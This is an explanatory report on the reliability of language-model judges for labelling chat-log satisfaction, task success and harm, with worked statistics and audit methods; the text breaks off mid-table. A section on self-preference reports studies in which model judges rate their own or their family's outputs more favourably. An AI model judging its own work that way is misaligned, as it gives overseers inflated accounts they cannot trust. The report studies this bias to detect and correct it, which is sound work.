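*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) found that people can agree with language models about satisfaction more than they agree with each other. The study used language models to simulate conversations between a customer and a booking assistant, which adapted to the customer's personality in some versions but not in others. Two more models, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, judged which of two conversations the customer would have found more satisfying.

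The researchers then recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Two people judged each of 175 pairs without knowing which version was which, and could answer "About the same".

| Comparison | Agreement, all answers | Kappa | Agreement, ties excluded | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with person | 47.4% | 0.189 | 65.1% | 0.304 |
| Person with model (average of two) | 59.0% | 0.337 | 76.3% | 0.525 |

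This can happen even if the models have no special insight. Suppose every pair has a typical answer, and each person independently gives it 77.5% of the time. Two people will then agree on 0.775² + 0.225², or about 65%, of pairs, while a model that always gives the typical answer will agree with each person on 77.5%. The model's agreement is higher because only the person it is compared with departs from the typical answer, whereas either of two people can. The study's figures without ties, 65.1% and 76.3%, are close to these.

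The models could therefore be good substitutes for an average reader. However, the average reader's judgment can't be checked against actual satisfaction, because the customers were simulated and had none.

The models also differed systematically from people in how often they called a tie, which people did in 22% of their ratings, Gemma 4 in 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini in 7.4%. A model that splits the true ties evenly will overstate how often one version wins, but it won't change which version is ahead. The error is worse if the model consistently favours one version. Suppose people prefer version A in 40 of 100 pairs and version B in 38, and see no difference in the other 22. If A is warmer and the model gives it 18 of those ties, the model could report a clear win of 58 to 42 where people saw a negligible difference. An analyst should compare the model's share of ties with people's, as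 well as checking the kappa, and do the same for labels such as "neutral" and "unknown".

### What a reference label means when readers disagree

Readers can disagree because some were careless or misunderstood the instructions. The text then has a correct reading, and asking more people will usually reveal it. But readers can also disagree because the text doesn't contain enough information to decide, and then the majority label is only the more common guess.

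Treating that guess as the truth can distort totals. Suppose 100 conversations end with "ok thanks" and, for each one, six out of ten readers think the user is satisfied. A majority vote labels all 100 users satisfied, while averaging the readers' answers gives 60%. A classifier that matched the majority perfectly would score 100% for accuracy but report 40 more satisfied users than the average implies. The 60% may also be wrong, because it measures what readers believe about users they have never met.

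An analyst should therefore keep each reader's label, not just the majority's. If readers are split on most conversations, a better prompt or a newer model won't fix the label, because there is no agreed answer. Several questions about events in the text usually work better than one about feelings. Readers can point to the words in which a user says that a reply is wrong, asks for the same thing again or accepts a corrected version. For the museum applicant, the record would show one complaint, one successful correction and a "thanks", with satisfaction marked as unknown.

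## Comparing satisfaction labels with users' own ratings and task results

A satisfaction label might describe how satisfied the user seems to an outside reader, how satisfied the user felt, or whether the user completed the task. These can differ within a single chat. For example, a user who asks for help with an application letter to a museum might reply "ok thanks" to the draft. Readers might take this as satisfaction when the user is annoyed, and the letter may still be too long for the museum's application form.

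Each meaning of satisfaction needs its own test. Third-party annotators show how readers judge a conversation, users' own ratings show how they felt, and a record of the outcome, such as a refund in a company's database, shows whether the task succeeded. Some studies use only annotators but still describe the result as satisfaction. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), for example, had a DeepSeek model score "human satisfaction" from 1 to 5 and found that manual reviews agreed in over 87% of cases. The programmers themselves gave no ratings, so this figure measures agreement between the reviewers and the model. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues told their annotators to ignore task success, so a high score in that study doesn't imply that the annotators thought the customer got a booking.

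### Annotators who agree with each other but not with users

Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) compared annotators' ratings with users' own in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*. The users were Alexa users whom an assistant guided through recipes and DIY tasks and then asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Three annotators read 100 of the rated conversations, 20 for each rating, and rated them from the user's perspective. The researchers then counted ratings of 1 and 2 as negative and the rest as positive. The annotators agreed with one another on 80% of conversations (kappa 0.59) but with the users on only 61% (kappa 0.22). Because the sample had equal numbers of each rating, 60% of the users' ratings were positive, so an annotator who always answered "positive" would have agreed with the users almost as often.

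Ferreira and colleagues attribute the gap to stricter standards, since the annotators' average rating was 2.7 and the users' was 3.4. But 3.4 is the users' average for all the rated conversations. The sample had 20 conversations at each rating, so the users' average for it was 3.0, and the annotators were stricter by about 0.3 points. Strictness alone also wouldn't change how the conversations ranked, yet the rank correlation between annotators and users was only 0.24.

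Outside readers may also not know everything the user wanted. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users. The language model playing the user was given the user's full need and rated the result against it, while another model and two human annotators judged from outside. The annotators agreed more with the outside model (weighted kappas of 0.52 and 0.60) than with the simulated user, but the simulated user's ratings better separated successful results from failures. An analyst who chose between the two models by their agreement with people would have picked the one worse at telling successes from failures.

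### Customer-support conversations

Satisfaction labels matched users' own ratings most closely in customer support. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, had GPT-4.1 estimate satisfaction from 1 to 5 in 8,880 conversations between a consumer-goods company and its customers over 30 days. Some were chats with an automated assistant and others were phone calls. Customers had rated 537 of the conversations, either in the chat or in a later survey. The model's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the in-chat ratings (385 conversations) and 0.54 with the survey ratings (81 cases).

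The researchers' employer, Dimension Labs, built the platform that produced the labels. The researchers ran the prompt only once, so the study doesn't show how much the scores would vary between runs. But they read all 83 in-chat conversations in which the model's score differed from the customer's rating by two points or more, and the errors fell into clear patterns.

The model's estimate was too high in 39 of the 83 conversations. In 23 of these, the assistant was fluent and polite but didn't complete the customer's task. One customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack and got general guidance. The model predicted a 4, but the customer gave a 1. In the other 44 conversations, the estimate was too low, and 29 of these customers were happy with how the company was handling a problem it hadn't yet solved. One customer who asked to speak to a human gave a 5 where the model predicted a 2.

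These customers rated the service they received, so even an accurate rating can't replace a task result. Some ratings were also wrong. One customer called the assistant very helpful but gave it the lowest score, explaining that they "wanted to press something".

Excluding every conversation where the classifier's label and the user's rating differ by two points or more raises the correlation to 0.914. Removing the largest errors improves the correlation of almost any classifier, so this increase isn't evidence of better accuracy. An analyst also can't identify those errors in conversations without ratings. Hong and Potteiger acknowledge that a revised prompt would have to be tested on new data to confirm the gain.

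### Research reports and personal taste

Judges did much worse in a study of reports written for individual researchers. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that infers a researcher's interests from chosen papers, suggests ways to tailor a report, and then writes it. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer scientists reviewed the tool's outputs and were satisfied with 73% of them.

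The researchers then had four language models predict whether a user had liked particular outputs. They gave each model the material the user had seen, a definition of the quality in question and six examples. For every disliked output, the test included two that the same user had liked, one chosen at random and one chosen for its similar style. Always guessing "liked" would therefore have been right two-thirds of the time, and none of the models did significantly better.

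The models' predictions may still have contained some information. Suppose a model flags 50% of the disliked outputs and 30% of the liked ones. Its accuracy is 1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 70% = 63%, which is below the 67% for always guessing "liked". Yet 45% of the outputs it flags are disliked, compared with 33% overall. The result does show that these judges shouldn't replace the users' answers. Some of the users' reasons weren't in the text, as when users rejected a suggestion because they doubted that the tool could carry it out.

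Wang and colleagues measured how much information about a user improves a judge's predictions of that user's ratings. In their benchmark, paid Chinese-speaking participants used a chatbot to plan things such as trips, gifts and recipes, and rated every reply. Scores from judges given no information about the user, including the SPUR-style one, had correlations of at most 0.21 with these ratings. They then gave the judge a summary of the same person's profile and past ratings on other kinds of task, including what had separated a 3 from a 4 for that person. They also adjusted the judge's scores to match how the person normally used the scale. With both changes, the correlation rose to 0.36.

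Much of this gain came from knowing people's rating habits. Copying the rating that the user had given to a similar earlier reply produced a correlation of 0.33. Reading the new reply still helped to find dissatisfied users, with an F1 of 0.37 compared with 0.24 for copying. Most of these tests used Qwen3-8B, a small model. On a subset of 20 users, replacing it with GPT-5.4-mini raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.42, but most of the variation in ratings remained unexplained.

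Personal rating habits matter less in an average over thousands of users, because generous and strict raters partly offset each other. These habits can still distort a comparison between two countries or products if one has more generous raters than the other.

### Several scores, one impression

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) tested whether analysts can learn more by asking annotators about several qualities separately. Their 200 conversations came from ReDial, the film-recommendation collection that earlier satisfaction studies also used. Crowd workers completed 1,053 evaluations, each covering 18 qualities such as accuracy, trust and rapport.

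For satisfaction, a single annotator's rating had a reliability of 0.30, where 1 means that ratings reflect only differences between conversations and 0 means that they reflect none. Averaging several annotators helps:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one annotator and k is the number of annotators. The study had about five annotators per conversation, which gives a reliability of 0.69. Reaching 0.90 would take 21 annotators. Averaging reduces the effect of individual annotators' quirks, but the study didn't compare the annotators' ratings with those of the people in the conversations.

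The 18 ratings mostly reflected one overall impression. Annotators who found a conversation satisfying also tended to report trust and an intention to use the system again, and their ratings of accuracy, usefulness and clarity rose and fell together. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a general opinion influences every specific judgment. Ratings of rapport and humanness were more distinct, but annotators agreed less about them.

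GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern in the customer-support study. Its scores for overall satisfaction and for the outcome correlated at 0.94, and adding its scores for the agent, the outcome, the product and the customer's effort to the overall score didn't improve the match with customers' ratings. Some of the correlation may be real, since a conversation that goes well often goes well in every respect. But showing all five scores on a dashboard may add little evidence beyond the overall score.

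### Why the results differ

| Study | What the judge or annotator read | Match with users' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and Potteiger | Whole support conversations, including customers' reactions | Correlation 0.65 in chat, 0.54 in the survey |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Whole conversations with a cooking and DIY assistant | Correlation 0.24 |
| Wang and colleagues | One reply and the conversation before it | Correlation 0.13 to 0.21, or 0.36 with the user's history |
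| Balepur and colleagues | Tailored profiles, suggestions and report passages | No better than always guessing "liked" |

The amount of evidence in the text probably explains much of the difference. Support customers with a missing parcel often say so, and the model can read how they respond to each attempt to help. The judges in the report and planning studies had to predict a reaction that came after the text they read. The Alexa annotators worked from whole conversations, but users' spoken messages averaged about three words.

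The settings also differ in how much users agree on what counts as a good result. Most customers who contact support want the company to fix a problem or pass it to someone who can. Users differ more on whether a travel plan has enough detail or a research report is too general.

In the planning study's full dataset, 84% of ratings were 4 or 5, and such a narrow spread tends to lower a correlation. The studies also used different models, and the Alexa study used people. The table is therefore a poor guide to which judge is best, but it is a good reason not to assume that the 0.65 from customer support will hold for a general chatbot.

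### Who leaves a rating

Only about 6% of the support customers left a rating, so Hong and Potteiger used the model to compare their satisfaction with everyone else's. Its estimates averaged 3.62 for customers who rated their conversation and 2.91 for those who didn't. Anyone relying on the ratings alone would probably have overestimated customers' satisfaction.

Both averages are the model's estimates, and nobody can check the 2.91 against user ratings because users didn't rate those conversations. The model's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled among the rated conversations, but they may not among the unrated ones. For example, if more of the unrated conversations ended with a problem passed to another department, the model would tend to score them too low, and the true gap would be smaller than 0.71 points.

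On other services, unhappy users are more likely to respond. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system with 34% positive feedback, where a correction for who responded put the true figure at 83%. The effect of uneven response rates is easy to calculate:

observed positive share = q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × b)

Here q is the true share of satisfied users, a is the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and b is the chance that a dissatisfied user does. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, and 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. Then 44% of ratings will be positive. If the response rates are reversed, 95% of ratings will be positive. For the deployed system's two figures to be consistent, dissatisfied users would have to be about nine and a half times as likely as satisfied users to leave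 a rating.

It's impossible to tell from the ratings alone which case applies. A 44% positive share could also come from a product that satisfies 44% of its users, if all users are equally likely to respond. Morandi and Viswanathan found this problem in a test with simulated feedback. Their method came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true figure when they supplied rough information about response rates, but similar methods without that information missed by 22 to 33 points.

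Even with a stable rating system, changes in ratings may not reflect changes in satisfaction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of thumbs ratings for Claude were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. Because these users chose to give feedback, the paper doesn't treat the rates as comparable with those for general traffic, but it does treat trends within the ratings as informative. Those trends reflect satisfaction only if the same kinds of user keep responding. A more prominent thumbs-down button could lower the positive share without making anyone less satisfied.

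Voluntary ratings can also make a classifier look better than it is. About one in six Alexa conversations received a rating, and the ratings clustered at 1 and 5, perhaps because people with strong feelings were more likely to respond. It is easier to tell very satisfied users from very dissatisfied ones than to tell mildly satisfied users from mildly dissatisfied ones, so a test that uses these ratings may leave out the hardest cases.

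Researchers could get a better reference by asking a random sample of users for a rating straight after the conversation and reporting how many answered. They can also pay people to rate everything, as in the planning study. This avoids most self-selection in the ratings, but it replaces ordinary users with recruits doing assigned tasks.

### Satisfied readers and failed tasks

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested whether satisfaction indicates success in simulated customer-service conversations. AI agents handled requests for a shop or an airline, and a language model played the customer. A mostly automatic check determined whether the agent had done what the customer needed, for example by looking for the correct change in the company's database.

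Three outside readers rated satisfaction in 150 of the conversations without knowing the outcomes. Two language models' ratings correlated with theirs at 0.85 and 0.83. The correlation between two readers was also about 0.85, so the models matched the readers' ratings as well as could be expected.

Across all 150 conversations, people's satisfaction ratings had a correlation of −0.15 with task success, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People rated 40 conversations as satisfying, and the agent had failed in 23 of them (57.5%), close to the failure rate of 57.3% for the whole sample. Forty conversations are too few for a precise rate. In one test, the researchers stopped an agent after a few steps so that it never completed a task, and people still gave its conversations an average of 4.6 out of 7.

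A judge with more evidence and different instructions did better. It could read the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the company's systems, and its instructions put following company policy and resolving the task first. Across a larger set of conversations, 40.2% failed overall. The failure rate was 20.0% among conversations this judge approved and 32.7% among those approved by a judge that saw only the conversation and rated how it felt. Bodhwani and colleagues credit access to evidence for the improvement, but the judges' instructions also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

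The better judge was more useful for comparing agents than for judging single conversations. Its average scores put 25 agents in nearly the same order as their success rates (correlation 0.94). But when two agents had success rates within 10 percentage points of each other, it scored the worse one higher 31% of the time. Two similar versions of a company's chatbot are likely to have success rates that close.

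*GAUGE* doesn't measure how real customers felt, because its customers were simulated. Real people might notice a missing refund and complain, which would give readers more evidence. The pattern persisted when a different language model played the customer, but that customer was also simulated. The paper also reports a maths-tutoring test with human ratings, in which 12 of the 31 conversations rated at least 8 out of 10 had a wrong answer. It doesn't give the error rate for all the tutoring conversations, so the result shows that highly rated conversations can fail, but not that the ratings were uninformative.

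Real Alexa users' ratings were somewhat related to their progress. Users who reached the end of their instructions gave an average rating of 4.17, compared with 3.05 for those who never started a task. But the correlation between finishing and the rating was only 0.24, and users can reach the last step of a recipe without cooking it.

### A completion label that tracked concreteness

An analyst could instead ask the classifier directly whether the chatbot completed the task. Hicke and Tomlinson did this in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, using GPT-4o-mini to label conversations as completed, partially completed or not completed. To check the labels, they annotated 300 WildChat conversations, 100 with each label, without seeing the model's answers.

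| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A with annotator B | 62% | 0.25 |
| Model with annotator A | 52% | 0.29 |
| Model with annotator B | 39% | 0.12 |

The model labels most WildChat conversations as completed. Hicke and Tomlinson reweighted the sample to match the model's mix of labels in WildChat and estimated that the model would agree with annotator A on 72% of conversations and with annotator B on 81%.

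Those percentages are weak evidence that the label is much more reliable, because a program that called every conversation "completed" would agree with the annotators about as often. Based on the published counts, it would agree with annotator A on roughly 70% of conversations and with annotator B on more than 90%. Annotator B usually chose "completed" even when the model had chosen another label.

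The disagreements arose because the user had no definite task in many of the conversations that the model labelled not completed. If a user types only "Hi" and the chatbot asks how it can help, annotator A would tend to say that no task was completed, while annotator B would tend to call the conversation completed. Hicke and Tomlinson concluded that, apart from simple errors, the label mostly tracked how concrete the user's task was. They therefore treat it as a proxy for concreteness and interpret their completion results with caution.

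In this study, people who used Bing Copilot on more days appeared to complete more tasks. This might mean that experienced users get better results or that frequent users make more definite requests. A separate label for conversations without a task would help distinguish these explanations, because greetings would no longer count as successes or failures.

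## Testing whether labels reflect the labelling model's own framing

Framing bias is a systematic skew in labels or descriptions that comes from the labelling model or its prompt rather than from the conversation. Random labelling errors partly cancel in a large sample, but framing bias does not. Repeating the run won't reveal it, because every run is skewed in the same direction.

The bias can enter at four points, and each step exaggerates the one before it only slightly. In the museum applicant's conversation, the chatbot dropped a line about speaking Spanish and then put it back. If the analyst asks what the chatbot did wrong, the classifier will probably mention the dropped line, and the summary may then leave out the repair. If the conversation is grouped with worse cases, the model may name the cluster "Remove users' qualifications from job applications". Finally, the analyst may read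 the size of that cluster as the share of applicants whose letters the chatbot spoiled.

### Questions that require a problem

In its guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic warns first about forced categorisation. A facet that requires a judgement about every conversation will produce one, whether or not the text supports it. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, the facet is users' attitudes to running, and the labelling model might label a user who asks for book recommendations as disliking running because reading is stationary.

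This label is obviously absurd, but the error is harder to notice when a facet prompts Claude to find a fault in the chatbot's behaviour, because there is usually a small one to find. Claude will criticise even a chatbot that behaved properly, and will state the criticism plainly however minor it is. The resulting clusters can cover every conversation in the sample without showing how many contained a serious failure.

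Careful drafting reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's staff and the researchers revised the Oxford questions over several rounds, but Anthropic still withdrew one facet over a suspected misphrasing in its prompt. Anthropic now recommends giving the model an explicit "nothing notable" option, or using a separate classifier to select relevant conversations and clustering only those.

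### How much comes from the prompt

Cluster names can overstate a problem too. Anthropic reports that they may describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct, unhedged answer as "overconfidence". Each name combines an observation with a judgement. A reader can see in the text that the chatbot agreed, but whether it agreed uncritically depends on whether the user was right, which a two-sentence summary may not record.

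Part of the bias comes from the prompts. Tamkin and colleagues' published prompt for proposing broader categories includes the line "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred". The prompt for merging duplicate categories repeats this, so the preference applies twice at each level of the hierarchy. Other instructions work against this preference by telling the model to assume neither good nor bad faith.

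When Claude has to characterise a conversation, it tends to name an issue, even a minor one, and the cluster's name can then make that issue sound more serious. Cluster names also tend to emphasise the most worrying conversations, so they can sound more severe than the typical conversation in the cluster.

Anthropic gives no figures for the two causes, but an analyst could estimate them by naming the same clusters twice, once with the original prompt and once without the sentences about harm. If the second set of names is milder, the difference is due to the prompt. If people who read the conversations still find the new names too severe, the remaining bias comes from the model or from summaries that were already biased. The cause matters because a prompt is easy to rewrite, while correcting bias in the model may require switching to a different one.

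### Finding rare harms and counting them

This tilt has a purpose because Anthropic also uses the system to look for abuse, where missing a real case can be far worse than checking a false alarm. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on one topic, sent from many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. Blunt descriptions of suspicious patterns are useful for this work, provided that people investigate before acting.

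The same bias toward flagging makes the totals useless as estimates of prevalence. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations involve some harm, and that a classifier flags 95 of them along with 5% of the others. It flags 95 + 4,995 = 5,090 conversations. This helps an investigator, who can find nearly all the real cases by reading about one-twentieth of the log. But using the total to estimate prevalence would give a rate of 5.1%, when the true rate is 0.1%.

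Summaries of long conversations add to the problem. When Tamkin and colleagues' reviewers found that a summary had left out some of a user's requests, it had typically kept the more harmful ones, if there were any. If a user spends an hour on a tax return and then asks how to get into a locked phone, the conversation might therefore end up in a cluster about phones, even though the facet was meant to capture the user's overall request rather than any worrying one. This could also create a false trend. If conversations grew longer, more of them would contain at least one worrying request, and the harmful clusters would grow even if such requests remained the same share of all requests.

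### Whether a model favours its own conversations

Claude labels conversations in which Claude was the assistant, so a label such as "the assistant solved the problem" is partly a model's judgement of its own work. Researchers use the term "self-preference" for a model's tendency to favour its own output. Most of the recent studies test ratings of single answers, and a few test ratings of whole conversations produced for an experiment. None of the studies discussed here tests topic, intent or satisfaction labels on real chat logs.

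A model that rates its own answers highly may have written better answers, which can distort measurements of its bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of freely downloadable models judge pairs of answers. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi hardly biased, but this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers. When they instead compared different judges' support for the same answers, all four families' answers received more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

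*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested yes-or-no verdicts, the form of judgement closest to a chat-log label, on several benchmarks. On one benchmark of medical chats, self-preference moved models' overall scores by up to 10 points. With a majority vote of five models as the reference, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own answers about 1.5 times as often as those of unrelated models. Llama 4 Maverick judged its own answers more harshly than other models' answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear difference. Criteria that describe a fault were more susceptible to self-preference than criteria that describe a merit, which is a reason for particular caution when a company uses its own model to count its chatbot's mistakes.

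The nearest test to satisfaction labelling is in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), where four models scored how well chatbots handled complaints from simulated customers. After adjustment for how each judge used the scale, every judge favoured its own model family, by between 0.09 standard deviations (GPT-5) and 0.27 (Llama 3.3 70B). All four still gave GPT-5 the highest average score, including the judge from DeepSeek, whose own model came second. A bias of this size might change a reported satisfaction rate without changing which product ranks first, unless the products' scores are close.

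Whether judges rank or score conversations can reverse the result. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models judged simulated medical consultations without being told which model had played the doctor. On average, a judge ranked its own consultation about 0.6 places higher out of eight than the other judges did. Yet the two Claude judges scored their own consultations slightly lower than the other judges did. The scores are more comparable to a chat-log classifier's labels, because a classifier usually labels one conversation at a time, although these judges saw all eight consultations when scoring.

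*MHSafeEval* (2026) tested harm labels on messages from language models acting as counsellors. A Gemini model relabelled messages that GPT-4o-mini had labelled as harmful or not. The two judges agreed on 60% of the messages from GPT-3.5 and 62% of those from Gemini 2.5, which the paper treats as evidence that they didn't favour their own model families. But the agreement rates could be similar even if each judge was more lenient towards its own family. A more useful comparison would be how often each judge labelled each counsellor's messages as harmful.

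Much apparent self-preference seems instead to come from judges making more mistakes on questions they find hard, whoever wrote the answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated earlier experiments in which a judge preferred its own wrong answer to a better one. They replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judge often preferred that too. This accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in the earlier experiments. In a chat log, a model that misunderstood a request when answering it might misunderstand it again when labelling the conversation and wrongly record a success, even if the chatbot's name were hidden.

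### Whether the name matters

Tamkin and colleagues tell Claude in their published prompts that it is reading a conversation between a user and Claude. The evidence is mixed on whether such information affects the labels.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to rate sets of story ideas chosen from a fixed list, so that writing style could not reveal which model had chosen a set. Describing a set as "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had chosen it. Without these descriptions, the models showed no overall preference for their own sets after the researchers adjusted for the sets' quality and the judges' strictness and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between sets.

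Real model names had less effect in two other studies. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) swapped the names on cybersecurity plans, and the average score did not change. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which models had written a set of single answers, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A name may matter only if the judge identifies it as its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models used through their public websites associated good words with their own names. GPT-4o did not do so when used through the API, perhaps because it did not identify itself as GPT-4o there.

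### Languages and dialects

Clio writes its summaries in English whatever the language of the chat, so a complaint in Georgian reaches the clustering step as an English paraphrase. In the test on artificial chats with known topics, which used about 1,300 chats per language, accuracy ranged from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian. The gap is small, and chance alone would produce some difference between the best and worst of 15 languages.

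Real chats are harder to label, partly because they contain slang and sarcasm, which Tamkin and colleagues say the model could misread. Slang and sarcasm probably affect mood labels more than topic labels. A phrase that sounds curt in translation may be ordinary in the original language, and a classifier that mistakes it for annoyance would make one country's users look less satisfied than another's.

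The test did not cover dialects. The instruction for recording a conversation's language requires "Arabic" rather than "Tripolitanian Arabic", so an analyst could not use that facet to compare dialects. To test this directly, researchers could have native speakers rewrite the same chats in two dialects, keeping the request and outcome the same, and then compare the labels. If other speakers confirmed that the two versions had the same tone, any consistent difference in the labels would come from how the classifier handles each dialect.

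### Categories proposed by a model

Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on the artificial chats without giving it the categories that people had written. Most of the categories it created were sensible, but some would have given a reader a different impression of the chats. Many chats about geopolitics went into a category called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Chats written as requests for advice on academic cheating went mostly into a category with a similar name, but the next most common category for them was "conduct unethical scientific research or falsify results". That sounds like scientists inventing data, which is more serious than a student cheating on an essay.

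Categories written by people also have a framing. One of the hand-written categories, "Discussions glorifying violence and extremism", is not neutral. An analyst can have people and a model write lists of categories separately, label the same conversations with both lists, and count how many conversations each pair of categories shares. If one list splits a category that the other doesn't, or uses a harsher name for the same chats, people should read examples before choosing between them.

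### Tests an analyst can run

Each test changes one thing and relabels the same conversations. Labels vary somewhat between runs, so the analyst should first run the unchanged classifier twice to measure that variation. Only a larger shift suggests that the change affected the labels.

| Change | If the labels shift | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Add a "nothing notable" option | Some of the earlier answers were probably forced | The problems may be real, or the model may avoid the new option |
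| Use another developer's model | At least one of the models is wrong, and human labels are needed to find out which | The models may share the same tilt |
| Remove the chatbot's name | The labelling model reacts to the name | It may still react to a familiar style |
| Hide the chatbot's messages | The labels depended on what the chatbot wrote | The user's own messages are enough to produce the label |
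| Reword or reorder the categories | The total partly reflects the wording or the order | The label is stable, but not necessarily correct |

Hiding the chatbot's messages is most useful for labels that describe the user. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports early results from the Oxford group that link warmth from Claude with more positive users. Claude labelled both sides of these conversations, so a warm reply may have influenced its label for the user's mood. If the link remains when the model labels the user's mood from the user's messages alone, that explanation becomes less likely. If the link disappears, the cause is less clear, because the model has also lost context it needs to interpret short messages.

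The order of the options can have a large effect. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the positions of two answers, judges reversed their choice in 55% of pairs. Choosing from a list of categories is a different task, but shuffling the list for each conversation is an easy precaution. The most informative change to the wording is to replace a verdict with separate questions about what happened. Instead of looking for "uncritical sycophancy", the classifier can record whether the chatbot agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was correct. If agreement is common but agreement with false claims is rare, the original label was mostly applied to ordinary agreement.

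Inserting chats with known content gives a more direct measure of error, and it works even when nobody can read the real log. People, not the labelling model, should write these chats. Some should contain no problem, and the share of these that the classifier labels as having one is its false-positive rate on such chats. Others should be long conversations with one harmful request among many ordinary ones. If the summaries include the harmful request much more often than an ordinary request in the same position, they are biased towards harm. The analyst removes the inserted chats before calculating the totals.

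The best test for self-preference needs conversations with chatbots from at least two developers. A company with only its own logs can't tell whether another developer's model labels more strictly in general or only when labelling that company's chatbot. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of conversations with many models, could be used for this test, although many of its users were deliberately testing the models' limits.

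### A worked example

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 conversations with a chatbot called Alpha and 1,000 with a rival called Beta. Three models label whether each user ended the conversation frustrated. All the numbers are invented.

| Labelling model | Alpha users frustrated | Beta users frustrated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Alpha's developer | 12% | 18% | 6 points |
| From Beta's developer | 16% | 17% | 1 point |
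| From a third developer | 16% | 18% | 2 points |

On the Alpha conversations, the model from Alpha's developer finds 4 points less frustration than the model from Beta's developer does, but on the Beta conversations it finds 1 point more. Leniency alone would not explain this, because a lenient labeller would find less frustration in both sets. Relative to the other model's labels, its labels favour Alpha by 4 + 1 = 5 points. If only the first row were reported, this difference would be hidden, and Alpha's developer could announce that frustration is 50% more common among Beta's users.

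Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 5-point difference if the two models disagree about 100 of the Alpha conversations and 90 of the Beta ones, because the margin of error is then about 2.7 points. But comparing only these two models can't show whether one favours Alpha or the other favours Beta. The third model's gap of 2 points is much closer to that of the model from Beta's developer, which suggests that most of the tilt comes from the model from Alpha's developer.

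The analyst now removes the chatbots' names and runs that model again. It labels 15% of Alpha users and 18% of Beta users as frustrated, so its gap falls from 6 points to 3. The original gap was 4 points larger than the third model's, and the name apparently accounted for 3 of those points. The remaining point is too small to distinguish from chance, so removing the names would be a sensible fix. If the gap had stayed at 6 points, the model might have been reacting to Alpha's style or repeating Alpha's misunderstandings, and the analyst would have done better to use a different labelling model.

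## Correcting totals and comparisons for labelling errors

A classifier will mislabel some conversations even with a well-worded prompt and a well-chosen model. The analyst can measure these errors by having people label an audit sample, and then correct the totals. Running the classifier on more conversations does not replace this audit.

### Why more conversations do not remove bias

Labelling more chats narrows the margin of error but does not correct the classifier's bias. Suppose users are dissatisfied in 10.8% of chats, but the classifier flags 12%. With a million chats, the analyst would report 12% with the usual 95% margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, and would miss the true figure by about 19 times that margin. With 1,000 chats, the margin would be 2 points and the range would include the true figure.

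*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and estimated how much more the remote jobs paid. In 200 resampled datasets of the same size, the 95% confidence interval based on the model's labels never contained the true pay gap.

Asking the model the same question several times doesn't help much either. Zhang and Martinez (2026) had seven models judge each of 250 answers ten times in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. On the 150 answers that were split almost evenly between right and wrong, ten judgements gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that misjudges an answer tends to misjudge it again.

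### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A classifier's flags include the dissatisfied users it catches and the other users it flags by mistake:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

flagged share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

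true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the classifier flags 12% of a million chats, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, the true share is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.65, or 10.8%. In numbers of chats:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
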